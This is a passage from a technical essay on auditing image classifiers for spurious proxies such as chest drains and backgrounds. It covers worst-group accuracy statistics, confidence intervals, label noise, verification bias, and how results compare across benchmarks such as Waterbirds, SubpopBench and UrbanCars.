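$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

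For the 40 films, this gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 56% to 84%. The same formula gives a margin of only 3.5 points for the 72.6% accuracy on Waterbirds' 642 test images of waterbirds on land. To match that precision, the hospital would need about 660 films showing a collapsed lung without a drain. At the rate such films now appear, it would have to collect 165,000 films to find that many.

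The gap of 25 points between films with and without a drain has an interval of roughly 10 to 40 points. The hospital can be fairly sure that the classifier does worse on films without a drain, but not how much worse. The gap also does not establish that the classifier relies on the drain, because doctors often leave small collapses undrained and these are harder to see.

Wald intervals are unreliable for small groups and for scores near 100%. If a classifier labels 10 out of 10 images correctly, the formula gives 100% with no uncertainty. With 50 images and a true accuracy of 90%, the interval contains the true accuracy only 88% of the time. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in simulations of a different statistic, the gap between two models in how well they rank patients by risk. Its intervals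 contained the true gap 91.4% of the time for groups of 10 and 95.6% for groups of 200.

The Wilson interval handles these cases better by moving the centre of the range towards 50%. It contains the true accuracy 97% of the time in the 50-image example, and it gives a range of 55% to 82% for the hospital's 40 films. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it for accuracy and sensitivity, and *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) includes it in a toolbox for testing medical image classifiers on many groups.

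### The lowest of many scores

Among many groups, the one with the lowest measured accuracy often ranks last partly by chance, so the minimum tends to be lower than the true worst-group accuracy. An interval for a single group doesn't cover this error.

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% on each of 40 groups, and an auditor tests 50 images from each. If $F(m)$ is the probability that a group has at most $m$ errors, the expected value of the lowest measured accuracy is

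$$\mathbb{E}[\min_g \widehat{\text{Acc}}_g] = 1 - \frac{1}{50}\sum_{m=0}^{49}\left(1 - F(m)^{40}\right) \approx 80\%$$

The auditor would typically report a worst-group accuracy ten points below the true value. Dividing the same 2,000 images into more groups makes the error larger.

| Division of 2,000 images | True accuracy of every group | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 groups of 500 | 90% | 88.6% |
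| 40 groups of 50 | 90% | 80.0% |
| 100 groups of 20 | 90% | 70.4% |

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre et al., 2025) approximates the expected lowest score among $G$ groups as $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\ln G}$, where $\mu$ is the groups' shared true accuracy and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each group's score. For the 40 groups, this gives about 78%, which is slightly too low but close enough for planning. The lowest observed score is a nearly unbiased estimate of worst-group accuracy when one group is truly far worse than the rest. If one of the 40 groups had a true accuracy of 60%, it would almost always have the lowest score, so the expected lowest score would be about 60%.

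In simulations, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that six other summaries of disparity, including the gap between the best and worst groups, also overstated the true differences. The variance between groups is overstated, on average, by the average sampling variance of the group scores, so an auditor can estimate that amount and subtract it.

Putting an interval around the corrected figure is harder. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the auditor's own data and recalculates the result, but each redraw adds a second round of sampling noise. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups of 50, none of the nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero, even after the first correction. When Lum and colleagues also subtracted the noise from redrawing, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

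Mussard and colleagues suggest averaging the few lowest group scores, which is less sensitive to one group scoring low by chance. They tested this as a way to choose training settings, using image collections with eight classes and eight artistic styles. Choosing by the average of the three lowest scores gave better final worst-group accuracy than choosing by the single lowest on five of six collections, though some of the gains were within the margin of error. For an audit, the average of the three lowest is steadier but still biased downwards. It also loses the guarantee that makes worst-group accuracy useful, because accuracy can fall below that average if most future images come from the worst group.

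### How groups multiply

The hospital example has one proxy with two values. If an auditor suspects ten yes-or-no attributes, such as a drain, a pacemaker, a portable scanner or a text marker, combining them with the two classes gives $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ groups. Half of these groups are for collapsed lungs. The hospital has 200 collapsed-lung cases, so at least 824 of those 1,024 groups would be empty.

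Dividing data by even a few attributes can leave some groups with very few examples. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) divided 5,000 diabetes patients into 32 groups by sex, age and ethnicity. Only six of the 620 women over 80 were Hispanic, and eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten patients. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, only 57 of 156 groups were large enough to adequately test the gap between two models.

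Sutariya and Petersen let users set a minimum group size, which keeps the noisiest scores out of the results. But it also removes the rare combinations, where a proxy is most likely to mislead.

For a graded proxy such as brightness, the auditor must also decide where to divide the groups. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025), which uses tabular data rather than images, splits continuous attributes at the median or into quarters. The choice can change the score considerably. Suppose a classifier's sensitivity rises steadily from 60% on the darkest film to 100% on the brightest, and the auditor has 200 cases of collapsed lung spread evenly over that range.

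| Films counted as dark | Number of films | Expected sensitivity | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest half | 100 | 70% | ±9 points |
| Darkest quarter | 50 | 65% | ±13 points |
| Darkest tenth | 20 | 62% | ±21 points |

None of these cutoffs is the correct one, because a narrower group comes closer to the classifier's worst behaviour but makes the estimate less certain. A median split can also miss the problem. If sensitivity is 60% at both extremes of brightness and 100% in the middle, the dark and bright halves both average 80%.

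An auditor who tries several cutoffs and reports the lowest score reintroduces the bias of taking a minimum. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids this by calculating bounds that hold for a whole collection of groups at once, so an auditor can choose among them after looking at the data. One of its simulations used a variable running from 0 to 5 and prediction ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès bounded the success rate, the share of ranges that contained the true value, on all 1,275 intervals of the variable with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. With 95% confidence, the success rate was at least 80.2% on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2.

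The choice of groups affects both the measurement of worst-group accuracy and attempts to improve it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) applied GroupDRO and resampling with different groupings and found that some groupings raised worst-group accuracy while others lowered it.

### Wrong proxy labels

Nobody at the hospital has recorded which films show a drain, so it might use a second classifier to find out. Suppose that classifier gets the drain wrong on 10% of the collapsed-lung films, whether or not a drain is present. The "no drain" group then contains 36 films that belong there and 16 that don't. If the mistakes are random, the measured sensitivity of this group is

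$$\frac{36 \times 70\% + 16 \times 95\%}{52} \approx 78\%$$

The other group's accuracy barely changes, at 94%, so the measured gap shrinks from 25 points to about 17. A 10% error rate shrinks the gap this much because four times as many films from the larger group are wrongly assigned to the smaller one as would be if the groups were equal in size.

Mistakes that aren't random can shift the score in the other direction. For example, both classifiers may have trouble detecting faint drains. If the 16 mislabelled films included all eight drained cases that the hospital's classifier missed, the measured sensitivity without a drain would be about 64%, below the true 70%. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives a formula for this kind of error when auditors have only probabilities of group membership. The formula's two sensitivity parameters let an auditor calculate a plausible range for the error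 instead of assuming it is zero.

Wrong group labels also weaken training methods that depend on them. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analysed a case with two classes and two proxy values, where each of the two rare groups makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data. If a fraction $p$ of the proxy labels is wrong, the apparent share of each rare group is

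$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right)$$

When the noise rate is $p = 10\%$, a rare group that makes up $\pi_0 = 2\%$ of the data appears to make up 6.6%, and nearly three quarters of the images labeled as that group belong to other groups. Reweighting therefore gives the real rare images too little extra weight. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as $p$ grows, and that at 50% noise the reweighted model does no better than one with standard training.

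Their experiments refit the last layer of trained networks. On CelebA, methods that used the proxy labels lost accuracy on the worst group as label noise rose to 20%. At 10% noise, they already did worse than a method that ignores the labels and gives extra weight to images that a deliberately restricted model gets wrong. Noise had little effect on Waterbirds because the researchers refitted the layer on images from its balanced validation set, where $\pi_0 = 1/4$ and the formula returns 1/4 for every value of $p$. The Waterbirds result is therefore poor evidence that a method would tolerate wrong proxy labels on a hospital's unbalanced films. The researchers also chose settings using a small set with clean labels, which a hospital would have to create.

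### Missing diagnoses

The calculations so far require the hospital to know which films show a collapsed lung. In practice, it may confirm the diagnosis only for films the classifier flagged. It would then check 480 films, find 180 collapsed lungs and never learn about the 20 the classifier missed. Sensitivity calculated from its records would be 100% for every group, with or without a drain. The only error rate it could measure is the share of flagged films that are false alarms, here 62.5%.

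Some missed patients will get worse and return, so the records will look more complete, but they still won't be representative. If the hospital finds a quarter of the missed cases this way, it learns of three of the 12 missed patients who had no drain. The measured sensitivity for that group is then 28 out of 31, or 90%, instead of the true 70%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Collecting more films in the same way narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure but doesn't reduce the bias.

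To remove the bias, the hospital has to check some films that the classifier didn't flag, choosing them at random with known probabilities. It then weights each checked film by the inverse of its probability of selection. A simple random sample of 1,000 from the 9,520 unflagged films would contain about two missed collapses on average, and about one such sample in nine would contain none. The hospital could sample more heavily among films that scored just below the classifier's cutoff, as long as every unflagged film has some chance of selection. The people checking the films should not see the classifier's answers, which may influence their diagnoses.

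### Oversampling and corrected intervals

Auditors can enlarge small groups directly by searching for more examples of the rare combinations. Sutariya and Petersen built a test set from a large public collection of chest X-rays by sampling 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, or all the available cases where there were fewer. The resulting 1,757 X-rays represent rare combinations far better than a random sample of that size would, but with 35 cases, a sensitivity of 70% still has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

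Oversampling works only if the auditor already knows the proxy, because finding films without chest drains requires a record of which films show them. The extra films must also resemble those the classifier will be used on. Another hospital might supply 600 films of undrained collapsed lungs, but if it drains all but the smallest collapses, its films will be harder to classify than the first hospital's. Oversampling also changes the proportions of the groups, so the test set's plain average doesn't estimate everyday accuracy unless the auditor reweights the groups to match their proportions in use.

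Testing many groups also calls for wider intervals. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of groups. For 40 groups of 50 images each, with 90% measured accuracy, it widens the Wald margin from about 8 points to 14. In the earlier example of 40 equally good groups, the lowest-scoring group would typically score 80%. A one-sided Wilson bound with this correction would let the auditor claim only that this group's accuracy is above 59%, even though its true accuracy is 90%.

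An auditor who wants a list of groups to investigate can accept a weaker guarantee. Cherian and Candès also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly, because they consider a false alarm less serious than a false assurance. They applied this method to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five points above average, and limited the expected share of wrong flags to 10%. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also tests groups against a tolerated gap, and its simulations divide 1,000 observations among 26 groups. Neither correction helps with proxies that the auditor hasn't listed.

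### Pooling information across groups

Instead of estimating each group's accuracy from its own images alone, an auditor can use results from similar groups. A simple version moves each measured score $Z_g$ part of the way towards the overall average $\hat\mu$:

$$\hat\mu_g = \hat\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}\,(Z_g - \hat\mu)$$

Here $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of the group's score and $\tau$ describes how much true accuracy varies between groups. Small groups have large standard errors, so their estimates move furthest toward the average. The hospital's 70% sensitivity on films without a drain has a standard error of 7.2 points, and the average sensitivity is 90%. The estimate for these films becomes 83.5% if $\tau$ is 5 points and 77% if $\tau$ is 10 points.

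Across many groups, such estimates are usually more accurate on average than the raw scores. For the hospital, though, the formula raises the score of the group that a reliance on drains would harm. Pooling assumes that groups are similar, which may not be true if the classifier relies on a proxy.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, fit a statistical model that predicts a classifier's scores from each patient's true diagnosis, demographic group and other characteristics. They then simulate scores from the fitted model and use them to estimate the classifier's performance on each group. On simulated heart-disease risks and real hospital readmissions, the gains over the raw estimates were largest for small groups. But in simulations where scores depended on combinations of attributes, a model that treated each attribute separately did worse than the raw estimates.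 The researchers therefore recommend checking how well the model predicts held-out scores in each group, and using the raw estimate for groups where it predicts them badly.

Estimates of group accuracy on Waterbirds need to account for the combination of bird type and background. A given background helps with one bird type and hurts with the other, so its average effect nearly cancels out. Under standard training, the measured group accuracies range from 72.6% to 99.3%, but a model that estimates accuracy from separate effects of bird type and background, fitted with equal weight on the groups, would put all four between 84% and 87%.

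Herlihy and colleagues include a term for every combination and a penalty that shrinks terms the data don't support. With no penalty, their method returns the raw scores, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same estimate. On the diabetes data, it was much more accurate than raw scores for groups of 25 or fewer, and its intervals were up to 20% narrower while still containing the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from the method of Miller, Gatys and colleagues were narrower still but missed the true value too often. Most groups' intervals for the false negative rate (the share of readmitted patients whom the system failed to refer) remained wide and overlapping. Herlihy and colleagues caution against treating the lack of a detectable difference as evidence of equal performance.

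Hospitals that bought the same classifier could also pool their results. In *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), customers share only the average score and the number of cases for each group, which avoids exchanging patient records. Estimates improved even with data from just one other customer. The evaluations of these three pooling methods used medical records, other tabular data and speech recognition, so they did not test the methods' accuracy for proxies in images.

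### Accuracy in use and accuracy on the worst group

Weighting each group's accuracy by how often the group occurs gives the expected accuracy on the next case from the same source. For the hospital's collapsed lungs, this is $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%$, with a margin of only about 4 points. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines group-balanced accuracy, which weights the groups equally and is 82.5% here. The worst group's accuracy is 70%.

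The overall sensitivity of 90% is the most precise of these figures, and it is the right one for predicting how many collapsed lungs the classifier will miss next year if nothing changes. It is a poor guide to how well the classifier works for patients without a drain, who would benefit most from a warning because nobody has treated them yet. If the hospital moved the classifier to its emergency department, where perhaps 80% of collapsed lungs have no drain, expected sensitivity would fall to 75%. An auditor who knows the new proportions can use them as weights. The worst-group score is useful to a buyer who doesn't know them, or who cares about the patients in that group however few they are.

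Auditors can also choose weights to investigate why a gap exists. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reweights the whole population to match a group's mix of cases, then compares the group's performance with the population's. In the invented hospital, suppose that 36 of the 40 undrained collapses are small, compared with 20 of the 160 drained ones, and that the classifier finds 14 of those 20 small drained collapses. Reweighting the drained films to the undrained mix lowers their sensitivity from 95% to 73%, so the size of the collapse would explain nearly all of the gap. But the 73% rests mainly on 20 films and has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the drain could still have a substantial effect.

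## Benchmark experiments and whether their results agree

Even a worst-group score with no sampling error would describe only the images in the test. Whether it also indicates how well a classifier resists proxies in general is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that a benchmark is always specific, finite and tied to a context, so a high score cannot establish a general ability such as "visual understanding". Resistance to proxies may be another such ability. If worst-group accuracy measured it, training methods that do well on Waterbirds should also do well on benchmarks with other objects and proxies.

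Some results don't carry over even to a modified Waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group without changing the task, and most of the methods it compared lost notable worst-group accuracy. One of them, PDE, had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original images, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7%. The paper's own method held up, although a test designed alongside a method is likely to suit it.

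### SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to compare training methods under equal conditions. They applied 20 methods to 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text, and trained more than 10,000 models. For each method on each dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the combination that performed best on validation data, and retrained the model with those settings from three random starting points.

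The table shows some worst-group accuracies from the setting without proxy labels, where methods can balance only the class labels. CheXpert contains chest X-rays labelled "finding" or "no finding", grouped by patients' race and gender. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
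| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 35.0% |
| GroupDRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 31.1% |
| Reweighting | 71.9% | 69.6% | 73.7% | 25.0% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 38.0% |

Balancing the labels adds more than 30 points on CheXpert but only a few on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining does much better on Waterbirds, probably because it refits on the benchmark's balanced validation images.

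Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, which is 37.5% for the invented hospital's classifier. Suppose the maker lowers the cutoff for flagging a film, and the classifier now finds 36 of the 40 collapses without a drain instead of 28, and 156 of those with one instead of 152, but false alarms double to 600. Sensitivity without a drain rises from 70% to 90%, while precision falls to 24%. The network's scores have not changed, so a drain in the picture still raises them as much as before.

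The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On six of the datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave worst-group accuracy an average of 15 points below that of the best possible stopping point. The gap was only 1.8 points when they stopped at the highest accuracy on the worst label, a rule that needs no proxy labels. Many published comparisons tune their methods on validation sets with labelled groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests methods under harder conditions, with little data and a proxy that is also very strong in the validation set. It runs each method with true group labels and again with labels from an automatic tool.

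### Waterbirds against NICO++

Bell and colleagues used published worst-group accuracies from SubpopBench to check whether methods that scored well on one benchmark also scored well on another. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and last-layer retraining, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++. Scores had similar standard deviations on Waterbirds (6.2 points) and NICO++ (5.8), so the methods weren't bunched near the top of either benchmark.

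This reversal depends on which results one uses. In the SubpopBench table excerpted above, last-layer retraining is the best method on both benchmarks, but Bell and colleagues drew on other SubpopBench tables. Across the 17 methods in the excerpted table, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ results is about +0.4, or −0.1 without last-layer retraining. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, LISA, which trains on blends of images, did best on Waterbirds, and focal loss, which gives more weight to hard images, did best on NICO++.

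The scores on NICO++ are also very noisy. Its 60 objects and six contexts form up to 360 groups, so the 17,483 test images average about 49 per group, and the worst group may be much smaller. In the runs by Bell and colleagues, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%. These equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45, as expected from averaging three runs on a group of 15 images. If so, the best method beat GroupDRO by two correct answers across three runs. A score of about 35% from a single run on 15 images has a standard error of 12 points, so noise could account for much of the spread between methods on NICO++ and much of its disagreement with Waterbirds.

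### Three tests of a benchmark

Instead of averaging over conflicting benchmarks, Bell and colleagues asked which ones are valid. They propose three tests:

- **ERM failure:** Standard training should produce clearly different accuracies on different groups. Otherwise there is no real worst group to rescue.
- **Discriminative power:** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies, since a benchmark that gives them all the same score cannot rank them.
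- **Convergent validity:** The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third test requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic called $K$, which compares two versions of the same network on the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{WG}},\, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{WG}},\, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

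Here $X_{\text{WG}}$ and $Y_{\text{WG}}$ are the images in that group and their correct labels. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is the network after standard training, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network after group-reweighted training, which penalises use of the proxy. $K$ is high when the reweighted network assigns the correct labels much higher probability than the standard one does. Suppose the standard network assigns a duck in a forest a 20% probability of being a waterbird and the reweighted network assigns it 75%. The ratio is 3.75 and its natural logarithm is 1.32. The size of the published values suggests that $K$ is an average per image, in which case 1.32 is also the value for Waterbirds.

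$K$ measures more than how often proxy and label occur together. If a developer replaced every Waterbirds background with random noise but kept the record of which had been water, a count of co-occurrences would stay the same, although the network could no longer use the scene. Bell and colleagues found that $K$ fell as they added noise to the backgrounds, and rose as they added noise to the birds or strengthened the correlation between proxy and label. Using GroupDRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values of $K$ (correlation 0.97). $K$ can still be sensitive to confidence as well as accuracy, because a network that is almost certain of a wrong answer contributes a very large logarithm.

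The table gives their results for seven image benchmarks. The first two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. Convergent validity is the rate at which agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
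| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, a background benchmark with nine broad object classes, fails all three tests. It has no background labels, so methods balance the object labels instead. In the SubpopBench table, reweighting, a milder form of reweighting and a third balancing method all score 76.8% on it, the same as standard training. Animals vs. Plants passes the first two tests and fails the third. Bell and colleagues built it with a proxy that is hard to see (whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe), so this failure suggests that the third test works. MultiNLI, a text benchmark, also fails only the third test. That result is less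 certain, because it seems to depend on comparing $K$ between text and image networks, which a footnote in the same paper rules out. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so reweighting lowered the probability of the correct labels in its worst group.

Waterbirds ties for the highest convergent validity score, but its agreement with Citybirds raises the scores of both. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds, using the same scripts and group sizes but replacing water and land with rural and urban scenes, so the two have the same $K$ and tend to agree.

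### Choosing a method by the closest K

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer with a new dataset should calculate its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that performed best on that benchmark. They tested this rule on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. On five of them, the rule chose the best of three candidate methods or one that tied for best.

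Compared with GroupDRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks, the rule improves worst-group accuracy by only about 0.3 points on average. Compared with always using resampling, the best method on average over the valid benchmarks, it loses about half a point. Most of that loss comes from MetaShift, where the method it picks scores 72.3% and resampling scores 80.0%.

For CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, the closest benchmark is Citybirds, which contains images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The rule therefore recommends reweighting, the method that worked best on Citybirds. On CheXpert, reweighting reaches 73.95%, which is higher than GroupDRO (71.82%) but lower than resampling (74.21%) and the best method that Bell and colleagues found (75.08%).

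The match may also be a coincidence. In the SubpopBench table, methods that balance the two labels without any information about race or gender raise CheXpert's worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to about 74%. Using full group labels adds almost nothing. On Waterbirds, reweighting the labels gives 71.9%, while reweighting the groups gives 86.7% in the runs by Bell and colleagues. Most of CheXpert's difficulty therefore seems to come from one label being much rarer than the other. Group reweighting corrects that imbalance too, so $K$ can be high without a strong proxy, and two datasets with nearly the same $K$ may need different remedies.

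Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, was the closest thing to a real application. Bell and colleagues divided the photographs into 42 classes and used geographic region as the proxy. The closest benchmark is NICO++, so the rule selects focal loss, which scores 59.25%, compared with 58.65% for GroupDRO and 58.81% for resampling. A gain of about half a point would matter little even if it were certain, and focal loss was selected only because it did best on NICO++, perhaps by a couple of images. Dollar Street's low $K$ may be more informative than the recommendation, because it suggests that methods for resisting proxies are unsuited to that dataset. Objects such as stoves look different in different countries, and balancing the regions doesn't teach a network to recognise a kind of stove it has rarely seen.

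Calculating $K$ also requires group labels, both to train the reweighted network and to find the worst test group. When Bell and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random ones, $K$ became worse at detecting the proxy. A developer who has good group labels could compare the candidate methods directly on the new dataset, so $K$ would mainly save computing time. An auditor who has only a finished classifier cannot calculate $K$, because it requires training two new networks.

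An auditor could not judge a deployed classifier from even a perfect ranking of methods. The 69.1% for standard training on Waterbirds is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so classifiers trained the same way can differ considerably. A developer choosing a training method can reasonably use the average, but a hospital that has bought a classifier from one run needs to know how that classifier behaves on its own films.

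### Two proxies at once

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known proxy. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a benchmark with two. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each image combines a car, a background and a second object beside the car. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country backgrounds and objects, such as cows, in the same proportions. The two proxies are independent within each car type, so neither matches the car in only one training image in 400.

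The table gives accuracy for each combination, calculated from the published gaps and averaged over the two types of car.

| Training method | Both usual | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| GroupDRO with background labels | 97.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| GroupDRO with object labels | 97.5% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
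| GroupDRO with both labels | 92.4% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

An auditor who tested one proxy at a time would find that a classifier with standard training loses 13 to 17 points of accuracy, and might consider that tolerable. When both proxies mislead, its accuracy is 28%, which is worse than guessing. The two effects don't need any special interaction to produce this result. Adding the two separate drops on the stretched accuracy scale used for accuracy on the line predicts about 35%, not far above the measured value.

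Correcting for one proxy can make the other more harmful. With background labels, GroupDRO makes the classifier much more accurate on unusual backgrounds but lowers its accuracy on unusual objects from 86.4% to 69.1%. With object labels, accuracy rises on unusual objects and falls on unusual backgrounds. In both cases, accuracy on images where both are unusual rises by more than ten points, so someone who checked only this worst combination would miss the decline. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate gap for each proxy.

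The reported increase in reliance on the second proxy, the object, holds for images with a usual background. In these images, switching the object to an unusual one lowers accuracy by 12.8 points under standard training and by 28.7 after GroupDRO with background labels. When the background is unusual, the same switch lowers accuracy by 53.9 points under standard training and 52.3 after GroupDRO. A usual background offsets a misleading object much less after GroupDRO than under standard training, so the network may not have learned to rely more heavily on the object.

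Another method, SUBG, discards images until the labelled groups are equal in size, and it does increase reliance on the second proxy in every case. With object labels, an unusual background lowers accuracy by about 63 points when the object is usual and 65 when it is not, compared with 17 and 58 under standard training.

Methods that infer the groups have a related problem. Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then gives extra weight to the images it got wrong. On UrbanCars, training the first model for two passes through the data instead of one reverses which proxy the method suppresses more. The network picks up the background first. After one pass, its answers match the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time, and after two passes both figures are about 71%. When the first model trains for one pass, the final classifier's accuracy is 8 points lower on unusual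 backgrounds and 13 points lower on unusual objects than its average on data like the training set. With two passes, the losses are 23 and 5 points.

Li and colleagues had better results with Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several final layers on images altered in different ways and combines their answers. Its accuracy on UrbanCars fell by 2 points with unusual backgrounds, 3 with unusual objects and 6 with both. It needs no proxy labels, but the developer has to know what the proxies are to alter them.

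### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a proxy that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. The researchers made a test set called ImageNet-W by putting a similar watermark on every validation picture.

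With the watermark added, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Only part of that fall comes from mistaking other things for cartons, since the average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by less than 8 points. The watermark also covers the middle of the picture, which may explain much of the rest. The carton class gives better evidence of reliance on the watermark, because ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points even though the watermark should make them harder to recognize. Zero-shot versions of CLIP gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Li and colleagues found similar watermarked cartons in LAION, a huge public dataset used to train some of these versions.

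The ImageNet results are weaker evidence that suppressing one proxy strengthens another. When the researchers trained ResNet-50's last layer on pictures with altered textures, the increase in carton accuracy grew from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures. Several other cases they count as amplification involve one picture or a change of a few per cent in a gap.

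### Proxies shared by several classes

A proxy may also be associated with several labels at once. *Spawrious*, by Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), consists of 152,064 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In its one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background in training and a different one in testing. In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds in training. For instance, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and snow, and Labradors and corgis only in mountains and deserts. The test pictures swap the two pairs of backgrounds.

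In that example, the background narrows four breeds down to two, so a network has to learn something about the dogs to tell those two apart. It can still score close to 100% on images like those it was trained on while using the background to rule out the other two breeds. Every training picture follows this pattern, so there is no rare group for a method to reweight.

Accuracy with a ResNet-50 shows that the particular backgrounds matter as well as the design:

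| Training method | One-to-one: easy | One-to-one: hard | Many-to-many: easy | Many-to-many: medium | Many-to-many: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.5% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| GroupDRO | 80.6% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| CausIRL | 89.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |

CausIRL penalises differences between the features a network computes for different parts of the training data. Under standard training, the easy many-to-many test gives the highest score in the table's first row, and the medium test, which has the same design but different backgrounds, gives the lowest. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well standard training did, and offer no theoretical reason for the differences.

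The ranking of methods also changes with the network, even when the pictures and proxies stay the same. MMD-AAE, another method that penalises differences in features, averaged 71.9% with a small network, ResNet-18, the highest of the six methods tested with it. With the larger ResNet-50, it averaged 70.2%, level with standard training and more than seven points below the best method.

### Scores of 194 finished models

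Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared finished models instead of training methods. They tested 194 public vision-language models on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, without training them on any of the three. This is zero-shot classification. The developer writes a description $t_c$ of each class $c$, such as "a photo of a pickup car". One part of the model, $\phi_I$, turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers, another part, $\phi_T$, does the same for each description, and the classifier chooses the class with the most similar list:

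$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \text{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

The table gives rank correlations across the models, which range from 63 million to 3.6 billion weights.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

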